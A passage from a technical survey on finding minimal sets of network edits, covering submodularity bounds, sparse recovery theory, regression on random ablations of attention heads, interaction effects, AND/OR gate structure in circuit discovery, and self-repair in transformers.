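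The result is about preserving a layer's contribution, so it is more relevant to sufficient circuits than to flip sets. El Halabi and colleagues extend it to the network's output by assuming a limit $H$ on how much the later layers can amplify a change. If $k$ of the layer's $n$ neurons are kept, the squared output error is then at most $e^{-\gamma k/n}H^2$ times the squared size of the next layer's original inputs. When every neuron is kept, the true error is zero, but the first factor is 0.37 even with $\gamma=1$. The bound is therefore far too loose to show that a particular answer stays the same.

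In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) look for a few word replacements that change a text classifier's decision. They define the effect of a set of word positions as the best output score they can get by replacing any of the words at those positions. They prove that this effect is fully submodular for a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state, under three conditions: the state is a single number, its weights are positive, and the activation function is increasing and concave. Then raising the state at one word reduces the effect of raising it at another. The recurrent classifier in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it.

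Lei and colleagues also state that diminishing returns hold for a convolutional classifier that scores separate windows of words and keeps each filter's highest score. This result needs a stronger condition than they give. Suppose one window scores 1.5, and another scores 0 but contains two words whose replacements add 1.0 each. Either replacement alone leaves the maximum at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2.0, so the second replacement adds more than the first. The result holds if each window has only one replaceable word with one possible replacement.

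Without a proof, researchers can only measure the ratio for some groups of edits. Because $\gamma$ is the smallest ratio over all groups, each measurement gives an upper limit on it. A single low ratio therefore shows that the guarantee is weak, but an untested group may have a ratio near zero even if every measured ratio is high.

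## What sparse recovery theory adds

Sparse recovery theory gives conditions under which a greedy search finds exactly the right set, rather than one with a guaranteed share of the best effect. The theory comes from signal processing, where engineers reconstruct a signal from a limited number of measurements. Let $x$ be an unknown vector with $n$ entries, of which only $k$ are nonzero, and suppose we observe $p$ measurements

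$$y=\Phi x.$$

The known matrix $\Phi$ has one row for each measurement and one column for each entry of $x$. There are often fewer measurements than unknowns, so many vectors fit the data, and the problem is to find the one with the fewest nonzero entries. The positions of the nonzero entries form the support of $x$. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, but Tropp (2004) proved in *Greed is Good* that a greedy method solves it when the columns of $\Phi$ are close enough to perpendicular.

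### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The vector $y$ is a sum of $k$ columns, each multiplied by a coefficient. We scale every column $\varphi_i$ to length 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit, from the previous section, takes the following form for this problem.

```
ORTHOGONAL MATCHING PURSUIT
  S = {},  r = y
  while r is not zero:
      add to S the column with the largest |φ[i] · r|
      refit the coefficients of all columns in S to come as close to y as possible
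      r = y − (the fitted sum)
  return S
```

The earlier guarantee for this method concerned the size of the effect it achieves. Tropp's concerns whether it picks the right columns. The coherence $\mu$ of the matrix is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the sparsest solution whenever

$$k<\frac12\Bigl(1+\frac1\mu\Bigr).$$

For $\mu=0.1$ the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers $k$ up to 5.

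To see why, let $B$ be the largest absolute coefficient in the true solution. The inner product of $y$ with that coefficient's column is at least $B-(k-1)\mu B$, because each of the other $k-1$ columns can cancel at most $\mu B$. The inner product of $y$ with any column outside the support is at most $k\mu B$. With $\mu=0.1$, the two bounds compare as follows.

| k | Best column in the support, at least | Any column outside it, at most |
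|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7B | 0.4B |
| 5 | 0.6B | 0.5B |
| 6 | 0.5B | 0.6B |

For $k \le 5$, the search must therefore start with a column from the support. The residual after refitting is still a combination of the same $k$ columns, so the argument applies again at the next step. The residual is also perpendicular to every column already in $S$, so the search never picks a column twice and finishes after $k$ steps.

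The condition also makes the sparsest solution unique. If $\mu=0.1$ and the search reaches a remainder of zero with five columns, no other set of five or fewer columns gives $y$. We therefore know that the greedy answer is the minimum without the exhaustive search that would otherwise be needed to prove it.

Tropp derives the coherence condition from a sharper one that looks at a particular support. Approximate each outside column as well as possible by a combination of the support columns, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. Recovery is certain if the total is below 1 for every outside column. Consider three columns:

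$$u=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0),\qquad v=(0.8,\,-0.6,\,0),\qquad w=(0.96,\,0,\,0.28).$$

The best approximation to $w$ is $0.6u+0.6v$, and its coefficients sum to 1.2, which breaks the condition. The target $y=u+v=(1.6,0,0)$ has an inner product of 1.28 with both $u$ and $v$, but 1.54 with $w$. The search therefore takes $w$ first and ends with all three columns, although two are enough. The search still succeeds on some targets, such as $y=u-v$, whose inner product with $w$ is zero. Tropp proves that when solutions with $k$ columns are unique, any support that breaks the condition has at least one target on which the search goes wrong at the first step.

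A vector $y$ chosen at random almost never equals a sum of a few columns, so Tropp also bounds the error of an approximate solution. If $k\le 1/(3\mu)$, the error after $k$ steps is at most $\sqrt{1+6k}$ times the smallest error possible with $k$ columns, which is a factor of 4.4 for $\mu=0.1$ and $k=3$. A weaker guarantee holds when the search ranks columns imprecisely. If the search is only certain to pick a column with at least half the largest inner product, the guarantee for $\mu=0.1$ covers three columns instead of five.

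Basis pursuit is a slower alternative to greedy search. It uses linear programming to find, among all vectors that fit the data, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. The same conditions guarantee that it succeeds. The Lasso, a related method for noisy data, allows some misfit and penalizes the sum of absolute values.

### Restricted isometry

Coherence treats every pair of columns as if it were as similar as the worst pair. Restricted isometry is a condition on groups of columns instead. In words, multiplying by $\Phi$ must roughly preserve the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. In symbols, $\Phi$ satisfies the condition with parameters $s$ and $\delta$ if

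$$(1-\delta)\lVert x\rVert^2\;\le\;\lVert\Phi x\rVert^2\;\le\;(1+\delta)\lVert x\rVert^2\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ with at most }s\text{ nonzero entries.}$$

If $\delta$ is small, any $s$ columns are nearly perpendicular as a group. *Greedy Signal Recovery Review* (2008) reports Candès's result that, with $s=2k$ and $\delta=\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, minimizing the sum of absolute values exactly recovers every vector with $k$ nonzero entries when there is no noise. With noise, the error is at most a constant times the noise level, plus a term for the part of $x$ outside its $k$ largest entries. The result uses $s=2k$ because the difference between two candidate solutions can have $2k$ nonzero entries. If $\Phi$ mapped that difference to zero, both candidates would produce the same measurements.

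Restricted isometry needs fewer measurements than the coherence condition. When a matrix has many more columns than rows, its coherence can't be much below $1/\sqrt p$, so the coherence condition never covers more than about $\sqrt p/2$ nonzero entries. Under that condition, recovering 50 entries would take roughly 10,000 measurements. Suitable random matrices satisfy restricted isometry with high probability once $p$ reaches a constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. For 50 entries out of 100,000, $k\ln(n/k)$ is 380.

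However, restricted isometry is hard to check for a given matrix, because $\delta$ is defined over every group of $s$ columns, while coherence requires comparing only pairs. Restricted isometry is also a strong assumption. Elenberg and colleagues point out that most earlier guarantees for orthogonal matching pursuit rely on it, whereas their guaranteed share of the best effect needs only the weaker curvature bounds.

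### Random ablations as measurements

There are two ways to apply this theory to a network. In the first, each run ablates a random group of units. That run's row of $\Phi$ has a 1 for each ablated unit and a 0 for every other unit, $y$ contains the measured changes in the score, and $x$ contains the units' unknown effects. This assumes that the effects add, at least approximately.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which fits such a model to image classifiers. For each image, the score is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They ablated random groups of convolutional filters or rows of weights by setting the weights to zero, then used least squares to estimate a constant and one effect per unit. They compared the fitted model's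 predictions with the measured scores for new random groups of the same size. For comparison, they also predicted the scores by adding up effects measured one unit at a time.

| Network | Units | Runs | Share ablated per run | Correlation, COAR | Correlation, one unit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
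| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The regression predicts large ablations much better than separate measurements do, but it takes more runs than there are units, so it doesn't exploit sparsity. Its correlation of 0.65 also means the additive model accounts for only about 42% of the variance.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used far fewer runs than units. They assumed only a few attention heads matter for a given task, ablated random groups of heads, and estimated the effects with the Lasso. They balanced the groups so that each head was ablated about equally often. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they looked for the five heads whose ablation most reduces accuracy on grade-school math problems.

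| Method | Evaluations of the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward selection with measured effects | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| One-shot ranking with measured effects | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Lasso on balanced random ablations | 100 | −48.4 |

The result in the last row varied with the random groups. The average change over three repetitions was −40.6 points, and with 300 evaluations it was −52.4 points.

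Coherence can't explain why 100 evaluations were enough. Suppose each evaluation ablates every head independently with probability one half. Among the 523,776 pairs of columns, chance alone makes some pair correlate at nearly 0.5, even after subtracting each column's average. The coherence condition then covers only $k=1$. Covering $k=5$ requires $\mu<1/9$, which would take roughly 1,800 evaluations, more than it would take to measure every head separately. The estimate based on restricted isometry is more encouraging, since $k\ln(n/k)$ is only 27, but it has to be multiplied by a constant that matters a great deal at this scale. Bair and colleagues present the theory as informal motivation and rely on the measured drop in accuracy. That drop shows that the five heads matter together, but not that their effects add or that ablating any four heads would lower accuracy less.

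### Shifts as columns

The theory can also be applied by letting each column describe what one edit does to many outputs. Suppose column $\varphi_i$ is the shift in scores on $p$ prompts from edit $i$ at full strength, the shifts add, and each edit has an adjustable strength $x_i$. If $y$ is the shift a researcher wants, the sparsest solution of $y=\Phi x$ gives the smallest set of edits that produces it. The columns $u$, $v$ and $w$ above could be the shifts from three edits on three prompts. *Head Pursuit* (2025) uses a version of matching pursuit for another purpose, ranking attention heads by how much of their output a few directions explain.

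Here the network determines the coherence. Heads that do similar work cause similar shifts, and one such pair is enough to ruin the guarantee. Suppose two edits shift the scores on two prompts by

$$\varphi_1=(1,\,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varphi_2=(0.96,\,0.28).$$

Both columns have length 1 and their inner product is 0.96, so the condition becomes $k<1.02$ and covers only single edits, however different the other columns are. Even for a single edit, a small measurement error can change the answer. If the true target is $\varphi_1$ but we measure it as $(1,\,0.15)$, the measured target's inner product is 1.000 with $\varphi_1$ and 1.002 with $\varphi_2$, so the search picks the wrong edit.

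When the researcher ablates random groups of heads, the columns of $\Phi$ record only which heads were ablated in which run, so similar heads don't produce similar columns. Redundancy still causes a problem, because the effects of redundant heads don't add and the linear model is therefore wrong.

Tropp's cumulative coherence gives a less pessimistic measure for shifts. For each $k$, $\mu_1(k)$ is the largest total of absolute inner products between one column and $k$ others, and recovery is guaranteed if $\mu_1(k-1)+\mu_1(k)<1$. Suppose every column has an inner product of 0.4 with one partner and is perpendicular to all the rest. Ordinary coherence guarantees recovery only for $k=1$. Cumulative coherence guarantees it for every $k$, because both terms are at most 0.4 and their sum is at most 0.8. But it gives no guarantee at $k=2$ for the pair with an inner product of 0.96, because both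 terms equal 0.96 and their sum is 1.92.

Researchers have measured how much the columns overlap in sparse autoencoders. If the target is a change in an activation vector, the columns are the dictionary's feature directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that in standard dictionaries trained on vision models, the inner products between features cluster sharply around zero. The guarantee depends on the pairs that overlap most rather than on typical pairs, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also measures cumulative coherence.

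Even in an ideal dictionary, $n$ columns in $p$ dimensions have a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(n-p)/(p(n-1))}$. For 32,768 features in 512 dimensions, the ratio of 64 that Marks and colleagues used, this is 0.044, so the coherence condition can cover at most 11 features. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure that features have distinct effects on the output, because later layers may turn perpendicular directions into nearly identical shifts.

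### Recovery, prediction and the smallest flip set

Recovering the support, predicting ablations and finding a smallest flip set are different tasks, and a method may succeed at one and fail at another. Recovering the support means identifying the units whose true effects are nonzero. Predicting ablations means estimating the score for untested groups of units.

In the search for five math heads, Bair and colleagues compared the Lasso's top five with the top five from one-shot ranking. On average, the Lasso found 33% of the one-shot heads with 100 evaluations and 53% with 300, yet ablating its choices did about as much damage as ablating the one-shot heads. Two heads accounted for most of the effect, so the choice of the other three hardly mattered. If one-shot ranking is taken as the truth, the Lasso's support recovery was poor, but the result is good for someone who wants to disable the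 model's math ability with few edits.

A flip set also doesn't need to include the whole support. If the support consists of two edits, each with an effect of 1.0, and $\tau=1.0$, either edit alone is a smallest flip set, so a method can find a smallest flip set and still miss half the support.

For a single score with additive effects, accurate estimates of the effects do solve the flip-set problem. Sorting the estimates from largest to smallest is enough, and the support need not be small. We can even allow for errors. Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true effect, and let $E_k$ be the sum of the $k$ largest estimates. If

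$$E_k\ge\tau+k\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{k-1}<\tau-(k-1)\varepsilon,$$

then the top $k$ edits flip the answer and no smaller set does. With estimates of 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, $\tau=3.0$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the top two sum to 3.2, which is above the required 3.1, and the largest alone is below 2.95. The minimum is therefore two.

This result doesn't depend on coherence. With only one score, each column of shifts is a single number, which becomes 1 or −1 when scaled to length 1. So $\mu=1$ and the coherence condition covers nothing, yet the smallest flip set is easy to find. The earlier example with a threshold on each of two prompts showed that recovering the effects isn't enough when there are several scores.

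Sparse recovery looks for the smallest set of edits that produces a chosen shift exactly. This can also take more edits than flipping the answers, because any shift beyond every prompt's threshold flips them. Suppose the original answers lead by 1.0 on two prompts. An edit that shifts the scores by $(3,1)$ flips both, but producing exactly $(1,1)$ requires at least one more edit.

### When a good fit is misleading

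A linear model can fit the results of ablating a large random share of heads well and still misestimate the effect of ablating only a few. Suppose two heads are redundant, so ablating either one alone has no effect but ablating both moves the score by 3.0. If a researcher ablates each head independently with probability $q$, least squares gives each head an effect of $3q$, and the fit explains a share $R^2=2q/(1+q)$ of the variance.

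| Share of heads ablated | Fitted effect of each head | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.86 |

The fit improves as the ablations get heavier, because the other head is usually already ablated. But the fitted effect of a single ablation moves further from its true value of zero. With $\tau=2.0$, someone who relied on the fit in the last row would conclude that one ablation is enough, when the minimum is two.

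Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar contrast in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*. In ten models that answer questions about pictures, they blocked image information from flowing through random groups containing 75% of the heads. A linear model explained at least 77% of the variance in the answer's logit on average. But when they blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They suggest that other heads compensate for the blocked one.

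Their regression was still useful for its purpose, which was to find a sufficient circuit. When they started with all heads blocked and restored them in order of fitted effect, they needed fewer heads to recover 80% of the score than when they ranked heads by separate ablations. Most heads stay blocked in this kind of search, so the heavy ablations used for fitting resemble the sets being tested. A search for a small flip set, by contrast, leaves almost every head intact.

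COAR lies between these extremes. Ablating 5% of ResNet-50's filters removes 1,136 at once, and the main tests of COAR's predictions ablated at least that share. Shah and colleagues also tested small sets directly when they used the estimates to edit the classifier. In one case, ablating three filters changed its answer for a picture of a pen from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". The smallest sufficient set for that image therefore has at most three filters, though a single filter or one of about 258 million pairs might also be enough.

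### Adding interactions

Researchers can include interactions by adding a column for each pair of units, with a 1 in the runs that ablate both. The score is then

$$f(S)\approx\sum_{i\in S}w_i+\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}w_{ij}.$$

This is still linear in the unknown $w$'s, so the same recovery methods apply. For the two redundant heads, it correctly gives exactly zero for both single effects and 3.0 for the pair effect. But it has about $n^2/2$ unknowns instead of $n$. For 1,024 heads, there are 524,800.

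The number of measurements need not grow nearly as much. With ten nonzero terms, adding pairs raises $k\ln(n/k)$ only from 46 to 109. Computation is the larger obstacle, since an ordinary solver has to handle every column, and there are on the order of $n^d$ columns for groups of up to $d$ units. Each pair's column is also correlated with the columns of its members, with a correlation of 0.58 if each run ablates half the units at random.

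A Fourier transform removes these correlations. It writes the score as

$$f(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $T$ ranges over all groups of units. The term for $T$ has a plus sign if an even number of its members are ablated and a minus sign if the number is odd. Over all possible ablations, different terms are uncorrelated. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this form to find the large coefficients $F(T)$ without listing every group.

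1. SPEX chooses the ablations so that the coefficients fall into $2^b$ bins and the measurements reveal each bin's total. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain units switched from intact to ablated or the reverse. This changes the sign of each coefficient in a way that depends on the members of its group.
3. It reads the group's members from the pattern of signs, using a code designed to correct errors in transmitted data.
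4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave other bins with only one, and repeats.

This takes about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ runs, where $C$ is the number of separate binnings and $t$ limits the size of the groups the code can identify. Kang and colleagues used $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$. With $s$ large coefficients, the computation grows roughly as $sdn$ instead of $n^d$. In their tests, they masked words, sentences and image patches in the input rather than units inside a network.

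Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and that their method needs roughly a tenth as many. They observed that when a group has a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one member usually do too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups. Because decision trees learn such patterns easily, the method fits an ensemble of them to the results of random ablations, then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

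They also tested it on internal components, the 96 heads of three neighboring layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of the heads, then looked for the best heads to keep. On held-out questions, the pruned models did better than models pruned with the Lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers. But the test doesn't show that the method needs fewer runs than listing all pairs, because 96 heads have only 4,656 single and pair terms, fewer than the 5,000 runs used.

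Bair and colleagues used no interaction terms and obtained about the same drop in math accuracy with 300 evaluations as they did using ProxySPEX with 500. However, their search covered all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX covered only 96. They also gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget, so the comparison shows that modeling interactions was unnecessary for finding damaging heads in this case, but it doesn't show that interactions were absent.

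Once effects interact, sorting no longer finds the smallest flip set, even if every coefficient is exact. Butler and colleagues find the best set of a given size with an integer program, which searches over yes-or-no choices for each unit. Integer programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but with few coefficients theirs took negligible time compared with running the model. The resulting set is optimal for the fitted function, but it is optimal for the network only if the fit is accurate for all the competing sets. Uniform random sampling provides almost no evidence about small sets. With 96 heads, it ablates five or fewer about once in $10^{21}$ draws.

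Decision trees also have trouble when a large group matters but its smaller subgroups don't. The XOR network described earlier is an example. On the input $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, its output depends only on whether an odd number of $v_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ are ablated. Apart from the constant, the only nonzero Fourier coefficient belongs to all three nodes together, so the single and pair terms give no sign of it. In simulations with sparse interactions of this kind, Butler and colleagues found that the trees fitted poorly. The two redundant heads don't fit this pattern, because the coefficients for the pair, for each head and for the empty group are all 0.75 or −0.75, so the single terms do give a sign of the pair.

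## How edits interact: redundancy, synergy and cancellation

Neither the two redundant heads nor the XOR network fits an additive model, but they cause different problems for greedy search. The problem depends on how applying one edit changes the gain from another.

### Pairwise and conditional interactions

The interaction between edits $i$ and $j$ is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

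$$I(i,j)=f(\{i,j\})-f(\{i\})-f(\{j\})+f(\emptyset).$$

The last term is zero for the effect function used so far, but it matters for scores that start from another value.

| | f({i}) | f({j}) | f({i, j}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Cancellation | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Redundant edits have diminishing returns, so forward selection keeps its guarantee. Synergistic edits produce no gain individually, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing either one. The effects of cancelling edits may add, as in the table, but one of them is negative. The effect function is then not monotone, and adding an edit can undo a flip.

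The interaction value doesn't identify the mechanism. In a previous example, the late patch that blocked an earlier edit also had an interaction of −1.0 with it, although the two units have different functions.

The interaction can also depend on which edits are already in force. For a set $L$ of such edits, the conditional interaction is

$$I(i,j\mid L)=f(L\cup\{i,j\})-f(L\cup\{i\})-f(L\cup\{j\})+f(L).$$

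This is the change in $j$'s gain when $i$ joins $L$. The effect function is submodular exactly when the conditional interaction is never positive, and supermodular exactly when it is never negative. In the XOR network, ablating any odd number of $v_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ flips the output. If a flip counts as 1, the interaction between $v_1$ and $v_4$ is −2 in the unedited network but +2 once $v_5$ is ablated. Testing pairs only in the unedited network would therefore make the effect function look submodular when it isn't.

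Interactions among larger groups account for the difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that applying a set of edits changes another edit's effect by the sum of that edit's interactions with every nonempty group from the set. Measuring the edit's effect before and after applying the set gives this sum without listing the groups. But large interactions can cancel in the sum. The gain from ablating $v_5$ is 1 both before and after ablating $v_1$ and $v_4$, because two pair interactions of −2 each offset a three-way interaction of +4.

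### Restoring components and ablating them

Whether returns diminish can depend on the direction of the search. Let $V$ be the set of all components, and let $r(T)$ be the score when the components in $T$ work normally and the rest are ablated. The damage from ablating $S$ is

$$d(S)=r(V)-r(V\setminus S).$$

If $r$ is submodular, $d$ is supermodular. To prove this, consider the extra damage from ablating one more component $x$:

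$$d(S\cup\{x\})-d(S)=r(V\setminus S)-r\bigl(V\setminus(S\cup\{x\})\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the gain from restoring $x$ when everything outside $S\cup\{x\}$ is working. As $S$ grows, fewer other components are working, so under diminishing returns this gain increases. The extra damage from ablating $x$ therefore grows with $S$. By the same argument, if $r$ is supermodular, $d$ is submodular.

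Two-input logic gates are the simplest examples. An OR gate is active if at least one input works, and an AND gate is active only if both do.

| Gate | Restore one input | Restore both | Ablate one input | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring either input of the OR gate switches it on, so greedy search finds the smallest sufficient circuit in one step. Ablating either input alone does nothing, so the submodularity ratio $\gamma$ for damage is zero. For the AND gate, ablating either input switches it off, but restoring either input alone does nothing, so $\gamma$ for restoring is zero. Greedy search can therefore work for restoring and fail for ablating on the same network, or the reverse.

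Forward selection can fail both when ablating and when restoring inputs if a network contains both AND and OR gates. Suppose one AND gate and one OR gate have two separate inputs each, and the score is the number of active gates. Switching both gates off takes three ablations, but after forward selection ablates one input to the AND gate, no single further ablation lowers the score. Switching both gates on takes three restorations, but after forward selection restores one input to the OR gate, no single further restoration raises the score.

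The proof assumes that a restored component goes back to computing its own output. Denoising instead inserts a value saved from a clean run, even if earlier components are still corrupted. Reversing a result about noising therefore doesn't automatically give a valid result about denoising.

There is a similar reversal for sets of input features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a set's sufficient value as the probability that a classifier's prediction stays the same when the features in the set keep their values and the others are redrawn at random. The contrastive value is the probability that the prediction changes when the features in the set are redrawn and the others keep their values. A prediction either changes or stays the same, so

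$$v_{\text{con}}(S)=1-v_{\text{suff}}(V\setminus S),$$

which has the same form as the damage function. Bassan and Katz's team prove that, averaged over all inputs with independent features, the sufficient value is supermodular and the contrastive value is submodular. Here greedy search has its classical guarantee for changing predictions rather than for preserving them.

Averaging matters because, with independent features, the average sufficient value is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each group of features inside the set. For a single input, neither property has to hold. Suppose a classifier computes ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and $x_3$, all three bits are 1, and redrawn bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fixing $x_1$ raises the probability of keeping the prediction by 1/8 if no other bit is fixed, by 0 if only $x_2$ is fixed, and by 1/4 if only $x_3$ is fixed. A flip set for one prompt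 is closer to the single-input case, and activations inside a network are rarely independent.

### Why circuit discovery drops parallel paths

The difference between the gates also affects which edges a circuit search finds. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build both gates from two attention heads that each send 1 to a neuron. For a total input of $x$, the neuron outputs:

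| Gate | Output | Slope with both heads working (x = 2) | Slope with both ablated (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(x − 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(1 − x, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Attribution patching from the intact network estimates each effect from the slope at $x=2$, so it finds both inputs to the AND gate and neither input to the OR gate. Starting from the ablated network reverses the result.

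ACDC, which tests removals one at a time, keeps one input to the OR gate. Removing the first input it tests leaves the output at 1, so ACDC drops that edge permanently. Removing the other would now lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the tests alone determines which edge ACDC keeps.

Dropping one of the two paths is correct if the goal is a small sufficient circuit, but that circuit is not a flip set, because ablating the path it contains leaves the other path working. Chen and colleagues work out the smallest set for each purpose. A circuit that preserves the behavior needs every input to each AND gate and one input to each OR gate. The requirements are reversed for a set whose removal destroys the behavior, which needs one input to each AND gate and every input to each OR gate. Both sets need all the edges whose effects add.

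In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found that the OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, while the AND gates combined heads with different functions. In one OR gate, ablating one of two edges lowered the gate's effect only from 0.28 to 0.27. An edge counts as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising does, and as additive if both do. But if one search keeps many more edges than the other, some additive edges get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues compare circuits of equal size. They also acknowledge that the scheme can't identify XOR gates.

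### Products, activation functions and normalization

Transformers multiply activations in several places. An attention head multiplies the information at each token position by an attention weight, and a gated layer multiplies the outputs of two sets of neurons. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.1, and the information there contributes nothing toward the new answer. Raising only the weight, to 0.9, has no effect. Changing only the information, so that it would contribute 5.0 at a weight of 1, adds 0.5. Both edits together add 4.5, so the interaction is 4.0.

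Ernst and colleagues give a worked example in which the edited units are also in different layers. Unit $a_1$ equals the input $x$ and feeds two units, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which copy it. The output is $a_2a_3=x^2$. Adding $\delta_1$ to $a_1$ and $\delta_2$ to $a_2$ has the following effects:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal E(\delta_1)&=(x+\delta_1)^2-x^2=2x\delta_1+\delta_1^2,\\
\mathcal E(\delta_2)&=(x+\delta_2)x-x^2=x\delta_2,\\
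\mathcal E(\delta_1,\delta_2)&=(x+\delta_1+\delta_2)(x+\delta_1)-x^2\\
&=\mathcal E(\delta_1)+\mathcal E(\delta_2)+\delta_1\delta_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The extra term $\delta_1\delta_2$ is the interaction. Attribution patching on the unedited model estimates the two effects as $2x\delta_1$ and $x\delta_2$, so it omits this term. If the search applies $\delta_2$ and then recomputes the gradient, the estimate for $\delta_1$ becomes $(2x+\delta_2)\delta_1$, which includes the interaction but not the curvature term $\delta_1^2$.

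For $x=1$, $\delta_1=1$ and $\delta_2=2$, the separate effects are 3 and 2, but the joint effect is 7, so the interaction adds 2. The original attributions sum to 4, and re-scoring after applying $\delta_2$ raises the total to 6. With $\delta_2=-2$, the interaction changes from +2 to −2. The joint effect of editing the same two units can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, depending on the edits.

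The joint effect also depends on the kind of edit. Overwriting $a_2$ with 3 has the same effect on its own as adding 2 to it, but the joint effect of the two edits falls from 7 to 5. Overwriting $a_2$ blocks one of the two paths from $a_1$, and here that loss exactly offsets the gain from multiplication, so the interaction is zero.

When two edits feed the same neuron, its activation function makes them interact. If both push the neuron's input in the same direction, the interaction in its output is positive where the function bends upward and negative where it bends downward. The AND and OR neurons above are extreme cases.

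Normalization can make the effects of ablating two components interact even when the components share no neuron. Before each layer, most transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. Suppose two heads each write a vector of length 1 in the answer's direction, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it with length 2. After rescaling to length 1, the part in the answer's direction is $2/\sqrt8\approx0.71$. Ablating one head lowers this by 0.26, and ablating both lowers it by 0.71, more than twice as much, even though neither head's output depends on the other's.

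The effect can be minor in practice. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to renormalization. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that holding normalization fixed made the signal from backup heads clearer.

### Later components that compensate

When later components make up for an ablated one, interpretability researchers call it self-repair. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Ablating all three changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

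One explanation is that backup heads become active when the name movers fail. Another is that some heads counteract the name movers all along, and this effect disappears when the name movers' signal does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists two such heads in GPT-2 small as "negative name movers", which write in the opposite direction to the name movers and make the model less confident.

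Ahmad and colleagues tested these explanations on four larger models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the core signal from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$) to the value for a statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda=-1$). Most later components' contributions followed a straight line, $a+c\lambda$, whereas a component that switches on in an emergency should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range.

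The lines hold only between the two natural values of the signal. The researchers also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate for components in general.

A straight line fits both explanations. Suppose the intact model's score is 2.0 and a later component has a slope of −1. If the component contributes $-\lambda$, it lowers the score by 1.0 in the intact model and has no effect once the core is neutral. If it contributes $1-\lambda$, it has no effect in the intact model and adds 1.0 once the core is neutral, as a dormant backup would. The table shows the damage when ablating the core means setting $\lambda=0$.

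| Later component's contribution | Ablate the core | Ablate the later component | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −λ (standing opposition) | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 − λ (dormant backup) | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

In both cases, ablating the core raises the later component's contribution by 1.0, so the interactions are equal. But with $\tau=2.0$, the smallest flip set contains only the core under standing opposition, whereas it contains both components when the later one is a dormant backup. To tell these cases apart, a search has to measure the later component's effect after ablating the core.

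### Important units with near-zero attributions

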